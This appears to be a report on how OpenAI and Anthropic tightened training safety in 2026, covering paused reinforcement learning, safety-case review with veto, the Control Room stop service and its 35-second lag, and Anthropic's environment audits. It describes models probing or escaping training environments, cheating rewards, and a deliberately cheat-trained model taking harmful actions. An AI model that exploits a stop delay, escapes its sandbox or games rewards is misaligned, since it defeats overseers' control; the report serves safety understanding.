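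OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company says it now requires stronger isolation, and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

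On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to amount to a safety case, but says that each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They apply only to reinforcement learning and not to deployment, as *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) notes. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), describes the review process. A member of another team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If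 a new problem, such as a vulnerability, might invalidate the case, OpenAI is to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

That last provision allows for the assumptions to stop being true, which seems right. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the guidelines a good list to aim for, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about the habit of enumerating risks, and a list can indeed miss unknown faults, just as a world model can.

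OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, with internet access blocked. By November, it had made safety cases part of its procedures. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case. A central service called Control Room checks whether each job may continue, and all requests are refused if it fails. But the system stores recent authorisations to cope with the volume of requests, so a job can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after an order to stop. This is another stale check, and OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

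OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), also from November, adds that a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI's leaders had also proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross set capability thresholds. They did not say who would enforce this.

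Anthropic concentrated on the training environments, the simulated tasks and scoring programs from which a model learns. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says the company paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks and added a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape them. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by then, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or an updated classifier.

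An earlier change dealt with faults in the tasks themselves. In April, Anthropic froze its production environments for about a month, wrote a common specification for them, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before another training run could use it. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, wrong settings, and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Anthropic calls this process "re-certification", but it is a quality review and proves nothing about the trained model. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings.

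Such faults can change what an agent learns as well as spoil the evidence about it. Suppose a training task rewards the airline agent only if RES123 ends up cancelled, but the copy of the database shows that the customer has already flown half the trip. The agent can then earn the reward only by breaking the rule. To test the general effect, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, that model would take harmful actions to complete its tasks, while Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree.

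Anthropic thinks flawed environments contributed to its own incidents but were not the only cause. In a later assessment, it acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a deliberately misconfigured task with no permitted solution.
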